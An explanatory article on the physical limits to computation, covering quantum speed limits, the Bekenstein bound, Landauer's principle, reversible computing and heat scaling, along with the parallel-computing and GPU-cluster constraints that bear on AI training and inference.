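# Physical limits to computation in a given volume, and why adding networked computers brings diminishing returns

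## The basic terms: operations, delay, bandwidth and heat

The laws of nature limit what a computer of any design can do. Quantum mechanics limits how many elementary operations a given amount of energy can carry out per second. According to thermodynamics, losing information releases heat, which has to leave through the machine's surface. No signal travels faster than light, so a result from one part of a large machine takes time to reach the others. The related subject of parallel computing covers how much a task speeds up when many processors share it, and why each added processor usually helps less than the one before. Both subjects are relevant to the data centres where companies train AI models, and to how fast a machine intelligence could run or improve.

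### Bits, operations and heat

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two values, usually written 0 and 1. An operation is one elementary step of a computation, such as flipping a bit or applying a logic gate, a device that turns one or two input bits into an output bit. AI engineers count in a larger unit, the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, distinguish FLOPs, a count used for the total computation in a training run, from FLOP/s, a rate used for the speed of a chip. Because a single FLOP takes a great many logic gates, a physicist's figure in operations per second is not directly comparable to a chip maker's figure in FLOP/s.

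Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements a physical system could be in, given what an observer knows about it. If all the arrangements are equally likely, the entropy in bits is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so a system with eight possible arrangements has three bits of entropy. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has one bit. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, removes that bit from the cell. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy must move elsewhere, normally into the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat released is the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature.

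Resetting a cell is an irreversible operation, meaning that its input cannot be worked out from its output. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, is also irreversible, because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs. A NOT gate, which swaps 0 and 1, is reversible.

Ordinary chips use irreversible gates throughout and give off far more heat than the Landauer limit requires. NVIDIA's preliminary specifications for the H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, list a power draw of 700 watts and an 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon with 80 billion transistors. Practically all of that power becomes heat. Some of the heat comes from the memory beside the silicon, but if all of it left through the silicon's face, the flow would be about 86 watts per square centimetre. A 1,500-watt electric hotplate 18 centimetres across gives off about 6 watts per square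 centimetre.

### Serial and parallel work

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, uses payroll as an example in its tutorial on parallel computing. The steps in preparing one payslip are serial, because each needs the result of the one before. A clerk works out gross pay from the hours and hourly rate, then the tax, then the net pay. A second clerk working on the same payslip would mostly wait. Separate payslips do not depend on one another, so clerks can prepare them in parallel. Ten clerks get through 1,000 employees about ten times as fast as one clerk, and 1,000 clerks finish in the time it takes to prepare a single payslip, but any further clerks would have nothing to do. If a manager must check the total before anyone gets paid, adding clerks does not shorten that check.

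Strong scaling means adding workers to finish a fixed amount of work sooner, as when more clerks process the same payroll. This is harder than letting the payroll grow with the number of clerks, which keeps them all busy but doesn't finish the work any sooner.

Sometimes a computation is serial only because of the method used. The Livermore tutorial uses the example of the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Under that rule, the first 10,000 numbers must be computed in order. But Binet's formula gives any number directly from its position in the series, so all 10,000 can be computed in parallel. Showing that a task is inherently serial would require ruling out every such shortcut, which is much harder than showing that the current method is serial.

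### Training and running a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic whose result depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The arithmetic is arranged in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. A language model handles text as tokens, pieces that average about four characters of English. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes how training works. In a forward pass, the network processes a batch of text and predicts the next token at every position. A second pass, from the last layer back to the first, computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. This completes one gradient step, and the next batch starts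 from the new parameters. Batches typically hold one to ten million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, used about 3.2 million, which Avesani and colleagues equate to some 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Writing text needs only the forward pass. The trained model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the process repeats for the next token.

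Many processors can share the passages in a batch because each passage can be processed separately. But a layer can be computed only after the layer before it, a gradient step only after the previous step, and a generated token only after the previous token.

### GPUs, racks and clusters

This arithmetic usually runs on GPUs, parallel processors originally developed for computer graphics. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes a modern GPU as a set of cores that specialise in multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and are attached to fast memory. Google's TPUs and other AI chips have much the same design, and the limits on GPUs apply to them too.

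A clock signal keeps a chip's circuits in step, and each tick is a cycle. The H100 has 132 cores, each of which can do 4,096 FLOPs per cycle at the 16-bit precision common in AI. For this arithmetic, its clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second, or 1.83 GHz. Pedersen and colleagues multiply these three numbers to get a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The chip can do about 540,000 FLOPs per cycle, so most of its speed comes from doing many operations at once. Pedersen and colleagues also found that 608 training jobs on H100s in 2025 used about 25% of the peak on average.

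An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a large model. Avesani and colleagues calculate that 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes, and that training often takes four to ten times the memory of the parameters alone. They also estimate, very roughly, that a single GPU would need more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Developers therefore split a training run among many GPUs, by data, by layers or within layers, and the GPUs must keep exchanging results.

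A rack is a cabinet of such equipment. The Vera Rubin NVL72, a current NVIDIA design, joins 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors in one rack. A cluster consists of many racks on a common network. The *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) from Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design, distinguishes the links within a group of GPUs from the network that connects every GPU in the cluster.

The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs more than 150 megawatts, or more than 1,500 watts per GPU. That is about twice what the chip itself draws; the rest goes to other parts of the servers, the network and cooling. SemiAnalysis adds that the GPUs generally have to be in one place so that the links between them are fast. Heat makes it harder to pack them closely, because cooling equipment takes up room and, according to *The performance wall of parallelized sequential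 computing* (2019), lengthens the wiring between processors.

### Latency, bandwidth and distance

Latency is the delay before a message or result arrives, however small it is. Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link can move per second. *GPU Methodologies for Numerical Partial Differential Equations* (2021) combines the two in a simple formula for the time a transfer takes:

time = latency + (amount of data ÷ bandwidth)

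Suppose a link has a latency of 5 microseconds and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes per second. A single 8-byte number takes 5 microseconds to arrive, and practically all of that is latency. The gradient of a small model with 128 million parameters, at two bytes each, is 256 megabytes and takes about 5.1 milliseconds, of which latency is about a thousandth. Doubling the bandwidth would almost halve the time for the gradient but barely change the time for the single number. Programmers therefore bundle small messages into large ones where they can, but they can't do this when each message depends on the reply to the last.

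Throughput is the total work a system finishes per second, however long each piece takes. A chatbot service may complete thousands of answers every second even though each user waits half a minute.

Some latency comes from distance alone. Light in a vacuum travels 299,792 kilometres per second, so during one cycle of an H100's 1.83 GHz clock a signal could at best travel about 16 centimetres, or reach a point 8 centimetres away and return. According to the textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), electric waves in silicon move three to thirty times more slowly than light in a vacuum, which cuts the distance to between half a centimetre and five centimetres per cycle. For comparison, the H100's silicon would measure nearly three centimetres on a side if it were square. Light takes about 600 cycles to cross a 100-metre machine hall. Between cities, the signal travels through glass fibre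 at about two thirds of its vacuum speed. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives the resulting delay as 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres, which is over nine million cycles of the same clock. If a message and its reply can take no more than one millisecond in total, a training system's sites must lie within about 100 kilometres of each other.

These figures are minimums, and delays in actual machines are often much longer. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* puts a round trip over a high-performance network at roughly 5 microseconds, whereas light in fibre needs only one microsecond to cross a 100-metre hall and return. Switches, electronics and software account for most of the difference, and engineers can keep reducing that part. They can reduce the travel time only by shortening the path or, by at most a third, by replacing glass with a faster medium.

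### Three separate questions

People arguing about the speed of AI often conflate three questions that have different answers: how many operations a given volume can perform per second, how soon one chain of dependent steps can finish, and how much each added processor contributes.

Throughput is the number of operations per second that a volume performs. Energy and heat limit it, and a designer can approach those limits just as well with a very large number of slow parts as with a few fast ones.

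The speed of a chain of dependent steps depends on latency, which clock speed predicts poorly. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of the A100, the H100's predecessor, whose clock ticks every 0.7 nanoseconds. Even the smallest matrix multiplication takes this chip around 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. A program that launched dependent multiplications one at a time could therefore do at most about 220,000 per second. Part of the delay is set-up time, so the figure applies to one chip and its software and is not a physical limit. When a large model runs on many chips, delays between the chips also slow it down. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that these delays limit the speed of text generation more than memory bandwidth does.

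How much an added processor contributes depends on how much it must communicate. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* supposes a program in which each piece of work takes 300 nanoseconds and each exchange with another processor takes another 300. Two processors then spend half their time communicating, so together they finish no sooner than one processor that doesn't have to communicate. Utilization figures give only limited evidence of this effect. In the jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, average utilization was about 29% for jobs on 8 GPUs, 35% on 1,024 and 14% on 5,888. But the jobs also differed in other ways, including the models they trained, so the larger number of GPUs may not have caused the drop from 35% to 14%.

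People can easily mistake higher total throughput for faster responses. A company that doubles its GPUs doubles its peak FLOP/s and may serve twice as many users, but each user's text may appear no faster.

### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on these questions varies in scope. A physical derivation applies only to machines that meet its premises, but it applies to all of them, including those nobody has built. Its bound may be so far beyond present hardware that it does not constrain any machine being planned. The theory of parallel computing works the same way, but many of its premises concern the task, such as what share of the work is serial or how often the processors must communicate. Laboratory experiments test whether a derived limit holds in a real device and how closely the device can approach it, often using a single bit under careful control.

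A hardware measurement applies to the machine measured, and new chips can make it obsolete within a few years. It can also be wrong. The software for one training job reported 54% utilization, while the chips' own counters showed 26%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to a formula that counted arithmetic the model never performed. Training experiments show how particular networks respond to larger batches or more processors at the sizes tried, but applying the results to a network a thousand times larger assumes that it would respond the same way. Records from large clusters describe actual large-scale runs, but so much changes from one run to the next that causes are hard to separate.

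Engineering models combine such measurements with theory to estimate, for example, the largest training run that could finish in a few months. They help identify which constraint takes effect first, but their estimates depend on the assumed hardware. Forecasts of how quickly machine intelligence will improve are the least directly based on physics. They need premises about research, money and the nature of intelligence that chip measurements cannot supply, so they can show only what would follow if those premises were true.

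## Limits derived from quantum mechanics and gravity

Physicists have derived limits on computing speed and memory from four constants of nature: the speed of light c, Planck's constant h (which links energy to frequency), Boltzmann's constant k (which links temperature to energy) and the gravitational constant G. These constants don't depend on technology, so most disagreement about the limits concerns the assumptions used to derive them.

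### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann estimated how fast a given mass could process information. The estimate has two steps. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram has an energy of about 9 × 10^16 joules. In quantum mechanics an energy E corresponds to a frequency E/h. If each cycle at that frequency can process one bit at most, the limit is

mc² ÷ h ≈ 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram.

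The first step assumes that the machine can use its entire mass as energy, which no computer does. The second step, which Bremermann justified with the uncertainty relation between energy and time, has drawn more criticism. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), by the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd, reports objections that Bremermann misread this relation and overlooked that several states can share the same energy. The relation sets how long a system with a given spread of energies needs to change into a clearly different state, not how long it takes to measure an energy.

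### The Margolus–Levitin theorem

In 1998, Margolus and Levitin published a proof based on average energy in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. They asked how soon an isolated system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can reach an orthogonal state, which a measurement can always distinguish from the starting state. A bit makes such a change when it flips from 0 to 1.

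A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several energy levels. Let pₙ be the probability of finding it at energy Eₙ. Each component turns like a clock hand, at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap S between the starting state and the state at time t is the average position of these hands, weighted by the probabilities. S is a complex number that starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two states are orthogonal. Its real part is the sum of the terms pₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ), where ħ is h divided by 2π.

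The proof needs one fact from trigonometry. For every x that is zero or more,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

Margolus and Levitin apply this to each term and add the results:

real part of S ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ + (2/π) × imaginary part of S.

When the states are orthogonal, both parts of S are zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, and so

t ≥ πħ/2E, which is the same as h/4E.

Earlier results had limited a machine's speed using the spread of its energy instead of the average. The spread can be arbitrarily large while the average stays fixed, so those results did not limit the speed of a machine with a limited supply of energy.

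An equal superposition of the lowest level and a level at 2E reaches the limit exactly, alternating between two states. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 such flips per second. A system that passes through a long series of different states can change at only half that rate. For a kilogram converted entirely to energy, the two rates are 5.4 × 10^50 and 2.7 × 10^50 per second. Bremermann's figure was therefore within a factor of four of the proven limit, even though his argument for it was faulty.

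Real devices can run at this limit if E counts only the energy of the interaction that flips the bit. Lloyd's example is a quantum computer that stores bits in the magnetic orientation of atomic nuclei. But few states reach the limit exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies all of them and shows that a system cannot reach the limit if it is so noisy that every possible state has some probability.

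E is the energy present in the machine, and the machine need not use it up. In principle, a reversible computer can draw energy from a battery for each operation and return it afterwards. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on the energy a computation consumes.

### The Bekenstein bound

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits how much information fits in a region of a given size and energy. It comes from a thought experiment with a black hole, an object so dense that nothing can return after crossing its surface, or horizon.

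A black hole has an entropy proportional to the area A of its horizon, equal to kAc³/4Għ. Suppose someone lowers an object of radius R and energy E into the hole as gently as possible. According to general relativity, the horizon still grows by at least 8πGER/c⁴, which raises the hole's entropy by at least 2πkER/ħc. The object's own entropy disappears from view. If total entropy cannot fall, the object cannot have had more entropy than the hole gained. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to bits:

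information ≤ 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2).

The gravitational constant cancels out of the derivation, whose main premise is that the law of increasing entropy applies to black holes as well as ordinary matter. Most theorists accept this, but nobody has measured a black hole's entropy.

For one kilogram in a sphere ten centimetres across, the bound is about 10^42 bits. A more direct estimate of how much information such a region can hold is far lower.

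### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated the capacity of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, assuming that all of its mass is available as energy for computing and that its operator has perfect control over its state. The Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a maximum speed of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This total does not depend on the number of gates, because dividing the energy among a thousand times as many gates makes each gate a thousand times slower.

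To find the memory, Lloyd treated the litre as a box of light and calculated the largest entropy that the energy allows. The energy of thermal light in a volume V at temperature T is

E = π²V(kT)⁴ ÷ 15ħ³c³.

Setting E to 9 × 10^16 joules and V to one litre gives a temperature of 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin, which Lloyd rounds to a billion. The entropy of the light is 4E/3T, or about 2 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing by k ln 2 gives 2.1 × 10^31 bits, about 10^11 times lower than the Bekenstein bound for an object of this size. Other kinds of particle would add little, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the memory only tenfold.

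If the operations are shared equally among the bits, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10^19 times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, so each bit can flip roughly 10^10 times while one signal crosses the machine. Lloyd uses this ratio to measure how parallel a computer must be. If every step needed a result from the far side, the bits would be idle nearly all the time, so the machine can reach its full speed only on work that its parts can do separately. In a 100-metre hall of H100s, each chip completes about 600 clock cycles in the time light takes to cross the hall.

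Making the machine smaller shortens the time a signal takes to cross it. It also reduces the memory, so the same energy is spread over fewer bits and each one flips faster. The ratio of crossing time to flip time still falls, but it drops below one only if the machine is a black hole. A one-kilogram black hole has a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, about a trillionth of the radius of a proton.

| | One-litre computer | Black hole of the same mass |
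|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 5.4 × 10^50 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Memory in bits | 2.1 × 10^31 | 3.8 × 10^16 |
| Average time to flip a bit | 4 × 10^-20 s | 7 × 10^-35 s |
| Time for a signal to cross (for the black hole, to go round the horizon) | 3 × 10^-10 s | 1.6 × 10^-35 s |
| Crossing time ÷ flip time | about 10^10 | about 0.2 |

In the black hole, a signal can reach any bit before that bit next flips, so Lloyd calls the computation fully serial. Compression leaves the total number of operations per second unchanged but speeds up a single chain of dependent steps. It also removes nearly all the memory, leaving under five petabytes.

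The black hole computer is the most speculative part of the paper. Lloyd states that no known technology could compress matter enough to make one. A one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most 10^32 operations. Its output could be read only if the escaping radiation carried information about what had fallen in. Some work in string theory suggests that it does, but confirming this would require a theory of quantum gravity, which Lloyd did not have.

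### What the figures leave out

The one-litre machine would be a plasma hotter than the centre of the Sun, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. No known material could contain it, and nobody knows how to make such a plasma carry out a chosen sequence of logical steps.

Lloyd also calculated what error correction would require. Any real machine makes mistakes, and correcting one means removing the faulty bit, which releases heat. If the machine radiates faulty bits from its surface at its own temperature, it can remove them fast enough only if no more than about one in 10^10 operations produces an error. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in about 4 × 10^26 watts of usable power and release the same amount as heat, slightly more than the Sun's total output. The machine would then replace its whole energy content in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that it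 would have to run below the maximum speed.

*Engines of Parsimony* (2020) points out that the quantum limit on computation rises with a machine's volume, while heat can leave only through its surface. Heat therefore gets harder to remove as the machine grows.

Lloyd gives a lower figure for ordinary solid matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, each bit could take part in about 10^15 operations per second. That would give a total of 10^40 operations per second, ten orders of magnitude below the first figure. This version needs no nuclear explosion, but reading even 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years.

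### Does energy limit computing speed at all?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem sets a minimum time for reaching one distinguishable state. Deriving a limit on computers from it requires assuming that every operation moves the machine to a new distinguishable state, so that a thousand operations need at least a thousand times the minimum time. Jordan (2017) showed in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that this assumption can fail.

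Jordan's counterexample adapts a design by the physicist Richard Feynman. The machine has a set of working qubits, or quantum bits, and a clock register that counts completed operations. The possible stages of the computation form a line, starting with no operations done, then one, then two and so on. The forces between the qubits make the machine drift along this line much as a free particle drifts through space.

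For a computation of G operations, Jordan adds a long run of idle steps before the real operations and another after them. The machine starts as a broad wave spread over the first idle run, with a width comparable to G, rather than at a single point on the line. The wave moves through the real operations and ends up mostly in the last idle run, where the working qubits hold the answer. In one worked example, a measurement at the end finds the computation complete at least 88% of the time.

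The wave is about as wide as the computation is long, so it passes through only about three mutually distinguishable states, whether G is a thousand or a billion. A broad wave also has very little energy. The number of operations per second per unit of energy therefore grows in proportion to G, without limit. The time of each operation is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the operations still take place in the right order.

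The theorem still holds, since the machine never reaches a distinguishable state sooner than it allows. But one cannot infer a maximum number of operations from energy alone. The construction does not make computers arbitrarily fast. With forces of fixed strength, the energy shrinks as the computation gets longer, while the speed at best stays constant. Increasing the speed at a fixed energy would require the forces between the qubits to grow with G. Jordan left open whether any design could avoid this, and whether such a low-energy computer could withstand noise.

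Jordan thinks unlimited speed is unlikely and suggests deriving a limit from distance instead. Two qubits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them. With one qubit per atom and atoms 0.2 nanometres apart, light takes about 7 × 10^-19 seconds to travel between neighbours. For Lloyd's 10^25 nuclei, that would allow about 10^43 two-qubit operations per second, whatever the energy. This is a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, so solid machines would still have a speed limit without the energy argument, but a higher one.

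The published responses mostly accept the main point. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) agrees that a realistic bound also needs assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can send it. *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) is more critical. It argues that comparing Jordan's machine with the circuit of standard gates it imitates "could be unfair", partly because it was unclear whether the imitation allowed error correction using little energy.

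Sinitsyn nevertheless reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler example. A computer receives a long string of zeros and ones and counts the ones. It must then name a number, either 0 or n, that is not the remainder when the count is divided by 2n. An ordinary computer flips at least one bit for each 1 that arrives. Sinitsyn's computer has a single qubit, and each 1 turns it only 1/n of the way to its opposite state. With a control field of the same strength, this takes 1/n as long as a full flip. A measurement at the end can always distinguish a remainder of 0 from a remainder of n, which is all the problem requires. The method works because nobody needs to read the count along the way. It does not speed up computation in general, and small errors in the angle accumulate with every turn.

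Woods (2024), in *Quantum Frequential Computing*, kept the premise that Jordan dropped, that each operation leads to a new distinguishable state, and asked how speed depends on power. If the part of the machine that triggers the gates behaves classically, speed rises at most with the square root of power, so quadrupling the power at most doubles the speed. If that part uses quantum effects, quadrupling the power can quadruple the speed. Woods also proved that a general-purpose computer could achieve this in theory, but expects useful versions to be hard to build.

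*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) still uses the energy bound and states that quantum computers reach it, counting the energy of the interactions that carry out the gates. Jordan's example lowers the total energy of the machine's state but still relies on interactions of ordinary strength. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which energy to count, and Jordan allows that a limit on interaction strength might be enough to restore a speed limit. Energy alone does not bound computing speed, though it may well do so in combination with another physical restriction.

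### Loose and tight limits

Markov's 2014 survey, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, distinguishes tight limits, which real machines approach, from loose ones. Markov, a specialist in chip design, judged bounds like Lloyd's "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". The survey's example of a reasonably tight limit is Fisher's result on how far parallel processors in physical space can shorten a computation.

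Markov also describes how engineers get round limits by avoiding a premise that the limit depends on. According to a standard formula in optics, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not be able to print features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Chip makers still used this light for generations of chips labelled 45 to 22 nanometres, by changing the illumination and distorting the printing pattern to cancel the blur. Jordan's argument similarly avoids a premise of the energy bound, though only in theory.

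Lloyd's limit is far above the speed of existing computers. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10^21 operations per second. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too low, a one-kilogram computer running at Lloyd's limit would be more than 10^26 times as fast as all of them combined.

Most, but not all, of the gap between the Margolus–Levitin limit and real computers comes from energy locked up in the machine's mass. An H100 drawing 700 watts uses about 4 × 10^-7 joules per clock cycle. If only that energy counted, the Margolus–Levitin rate would be about 2 × 10^27 operations per second, against a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Each FLOP takes many gate operations, but far fewer than a trillion. Reilly and Lloyd attribute the inefficiency of ordinary electronics to the millions of electrons that move in each gate.

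Lloyd estimated that computers would reach the limit after 250 years of doubling every two years, but thought that pace highly unlikely to last. Markov gives the figure as 150 years and contrasts it with the chip industry's forecast at the time, which expected such growth to continue for another 10 to 20 years.

Limits this high can still rule out tasks whose size grows exponentially. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit and testing one key per operation, would try every 256-bit encryption key in about two minutes, but trying every 512-bit key would take it more than 10^71 years. Training and running AI models takes nowhere near that many operations. Every existing chip could run a billion times faster and still be far below even Lloyd's limit of 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter, so these limits do not constrain any current plan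 for chips or data centres.

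## Limits derived from heat: why surface area matters more than volume

For a large machine that runs continuously, heat sets a much lower limit on computing speed than quantum mechanics does. Doubling each of the machine's dimensions multiplies its volume by eight, but the surface that releases its heat by only four. How much this matters depends on the minimum heat an operation must release. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) traces the question of what that minimum is to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1948. The physicist Rolf Landauer answered it in 1961.

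### Landauer's principle

The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system into one, so anyone who knew the final state exactly could in principle work out the starting state. A memory cell can be reset to the same value whether it held a 0 or a 1 because it is not isolated. The information about which value it held passes into the surroundings, usually into the motions of atoms, where nobody can keep track of it.

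Counting the states gives the amount of heat. Suppose an operation takes a device from n equally likely states to m equally likely states. The device's entropy falls by k ln(n/m), so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

Q ≥ kT ln(n/m).

Erasing one random bit reduces two possible states to one, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, this is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

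*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the principle with a single particle in a cylinder. The particle represents 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half. Slowly pushing it into the bottom half with a piston erases the bit. The particle exerts an average pressure of kT divided by the volume, so halving the volume takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves the cylinder as heat.

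The minimum heat released by erasing a bit is lower if the bit is partly predictable, and it is zero if the cell is known to hold 0. An AND gate with two random inputs takes in two bits of entropy. Its output is 1 only a quarter of the time, so it has 0.81 bits of entropy. A gate that keeps only the output therefore loses 1.19 bits and must release at least 3.4 × 10^-21 joules of heat.

Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment from 1867, shows what would happen if erasing information took no energy. The demon watches the molecules of a gas and opens a door to let fast ones through one way and slow ones the other. This creates a temperature difference that can drive an engine, apparently without using energy. In 1982 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that the demon can in principle measure the molecules without releasing heat, but has to erase its memory before starting another cycle. Chattopadhyay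 and colleagues explain that this erasure takes, on average, at least as much energy as the demon gained. Otherwise, the demon could break the second law of thermodynamics, that total entropy cannot fall.

The released heat can be recovered. Letting the piston out slowly returns all the work but makes the bit random again. A device can absorb kT ln 2 of heat from its surroundings when it randomises a bit, and it releases that heat when it erases the bit. Condon and colleagues compare this to taking out a loan and repaying it. A computer must give off heat overall only if it erases more random bits than it creates, as ordinary computers constantly do.

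### Bennett's reversible computer

Landauer thought useful computation had to include irreversible operations. A machine could avoid them by keeping every intermediate result, but its memory would fill up, and clearing the memory would release as much heat as the erasures it had avoided.

In 1973 Bennett found a way round this. The machine keeps a record of each step with enough information to undo it. When the machine has the answer, it copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the whole computation backwards. This returns the record to its blank state without erasing anything, so only the input and the answer remain. Each step must be reversible. For example, the machine cannot replace two numbers with just their sum, but it can replace them with the sum and one of the original numbers.

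Bennett's method takes only a few times as many steps as the original program, but recording a program of t steps may take enough memory for about t entries. Later methods save memory by repeating parts of the computation. According to Condon and colleagues, nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both time and memory, to within a constant factor.

A computer must also dispose of any input it no longer needs. It can either erase the input, which releases heat, or recompute it from the output and use that copy to cancel the original. The second option is impractical for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but very hard to invert.

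### Why reversible computers still use energy

Reversible logic removes Landauer's minimum, but a machine that uses it may still lose energy. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed an idealised computer in which collisions between perfectly elastic balls on a frictionless table carry out the logic. It needs no power once the balls are moving. Bennett calculated that even if the balls started with perfect accuracy, the changing gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would randomise their paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the paths would release heat, as all error correction does.

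A more robust design makes use of the noise. In a Brownian computer, random collisions push each part backwards and forwards through the steps of its computation, much as molecules in water react and then undo the reaction. With no preferred direction, getting through t steps takes about t² random moves. A weak driving force speeds this up. Let p be the probability that a move goes forward and q the probability that it goes back, and let b be the difference p − q, which Hannah Earley calls the bias. Each net step forward then uses energy of

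kT ln(p/q) ≈ 2bkT when b is small.

Halving the bias halves the energy per useful step, but also halves the speed.

Friction works the same way. The drag on an object moving slowly through a fluid is proportional to its speed, so covering the same distance more slowly wastes less energy. In *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley derives this relation for any classical machine whose moving parts are heavy and slow. At high speeds, drag rises faster than speed, and the energy per step no longer falls enough for a reversible machine to scale better than an irreversible one.

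Earley finds a similar trade-off for quantum computers. Heat disturbs their states, so they must keep checking for errors. The probability of an error between two checks grows with the square of the interval, so checking twice as often halves the total number of errors. But the checks are operations too, and the Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how often a computer with a given amount of energy can perform them.

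### From area to the square root of area times volume

Earley assumes that any cooling technology can carry at most some fixed power φ through each square metre, so a machine with surface area A can release at most φA watts. Here A is the area of a smooth surface enclosing the whole machine. Folds or fins do not increase it, because their heat still has to pass through the enclosing surface.

If each irreversible operation erases one random bit, the sustained rate cannot exceed

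φA ÷ (kT ln 2).

Volume does not appear in this formula. In a large enough machine, an outer shell of processors would produce all the heat the surface can shed. The interior could store data, but any computing there would require the shell to slow down.

A reversible computer can make use of its interior. Suppose it has N parts that each complete v steps per second, and each step wastes an energy of cv, where c is a constant. The total waste is then Ncv² watts. Setting this equal to φA gives

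v = √(φA/cN), and so a total rate of Nv = √(φAN/c).

Each part must run more slowly as parts are added, but the total rate still rises. The number of parts can grow in proportion to the volume V, so the total rate grows as √(AV), where A is the surface area.

The computer scientist Michael Frank had found this result in 1999 for machines whose waste per step is proportional to their speed. Earley later argued that no other classical or quantum design can scale better, assuming that the machine is above absolute zero and that heat can get from the interior to the surface without much further loss.

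For a sphere of radius R, area grows as R² and volume as R³, so the irreversible limit grows as R² and the reversible one as R^(5/2). In a Brownian machine whose parts attempt g moves per second in each cubic metre, forward or back, the full reversible formula is

(4π/√3) × R^(5/2) × √(φg/2kT).

Doubling the radius multiplies the irreversible limit by 4 and the reversible one by about 5.7. A rate proportional to volume would rise eightfold.

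### A one-litre sphere

A one-litre sphere has a radius of 6.2 centimetres and a surface area of 0.048 square metres. At 300 kelvin, a perfectly black surface radiates 459 watts per square metre. If the sphere cools only by radiating into cold space, it gives off about 22 watts. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, so the sphere can sustain at most about 8 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

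The reversible limit also depends on the machine's parts. One of Earley's examples uses particles that each occupy a cube 10 nanometres wide. The table assumes that such particles fill the sphere and that each attempts 1,000 moves per second, an illustrative rate.

| | One litre | 1,000 litres |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 6.2 cm | 62 cm |
| Heat radiated | 22 W | 2,200 W |
| Irreversible limit, bit erasures per second | 7.7 × 10^21 | 7.7 × 10^23 |
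| Reversible limit, net steps per second | 5.2 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| Net steps per second for each particle | 52 | 16 |

Increasing the volume by a factor of 1,000 raises the limit on irreversible computation by a factor of 100 and the limit on reversible computation by a factor of about 316. Each particle in the reversible computer runs at less than a third of its former speed. The larger machine does more computation in total, but takes longer to complete a sequence of steps that each depend on the previous one.

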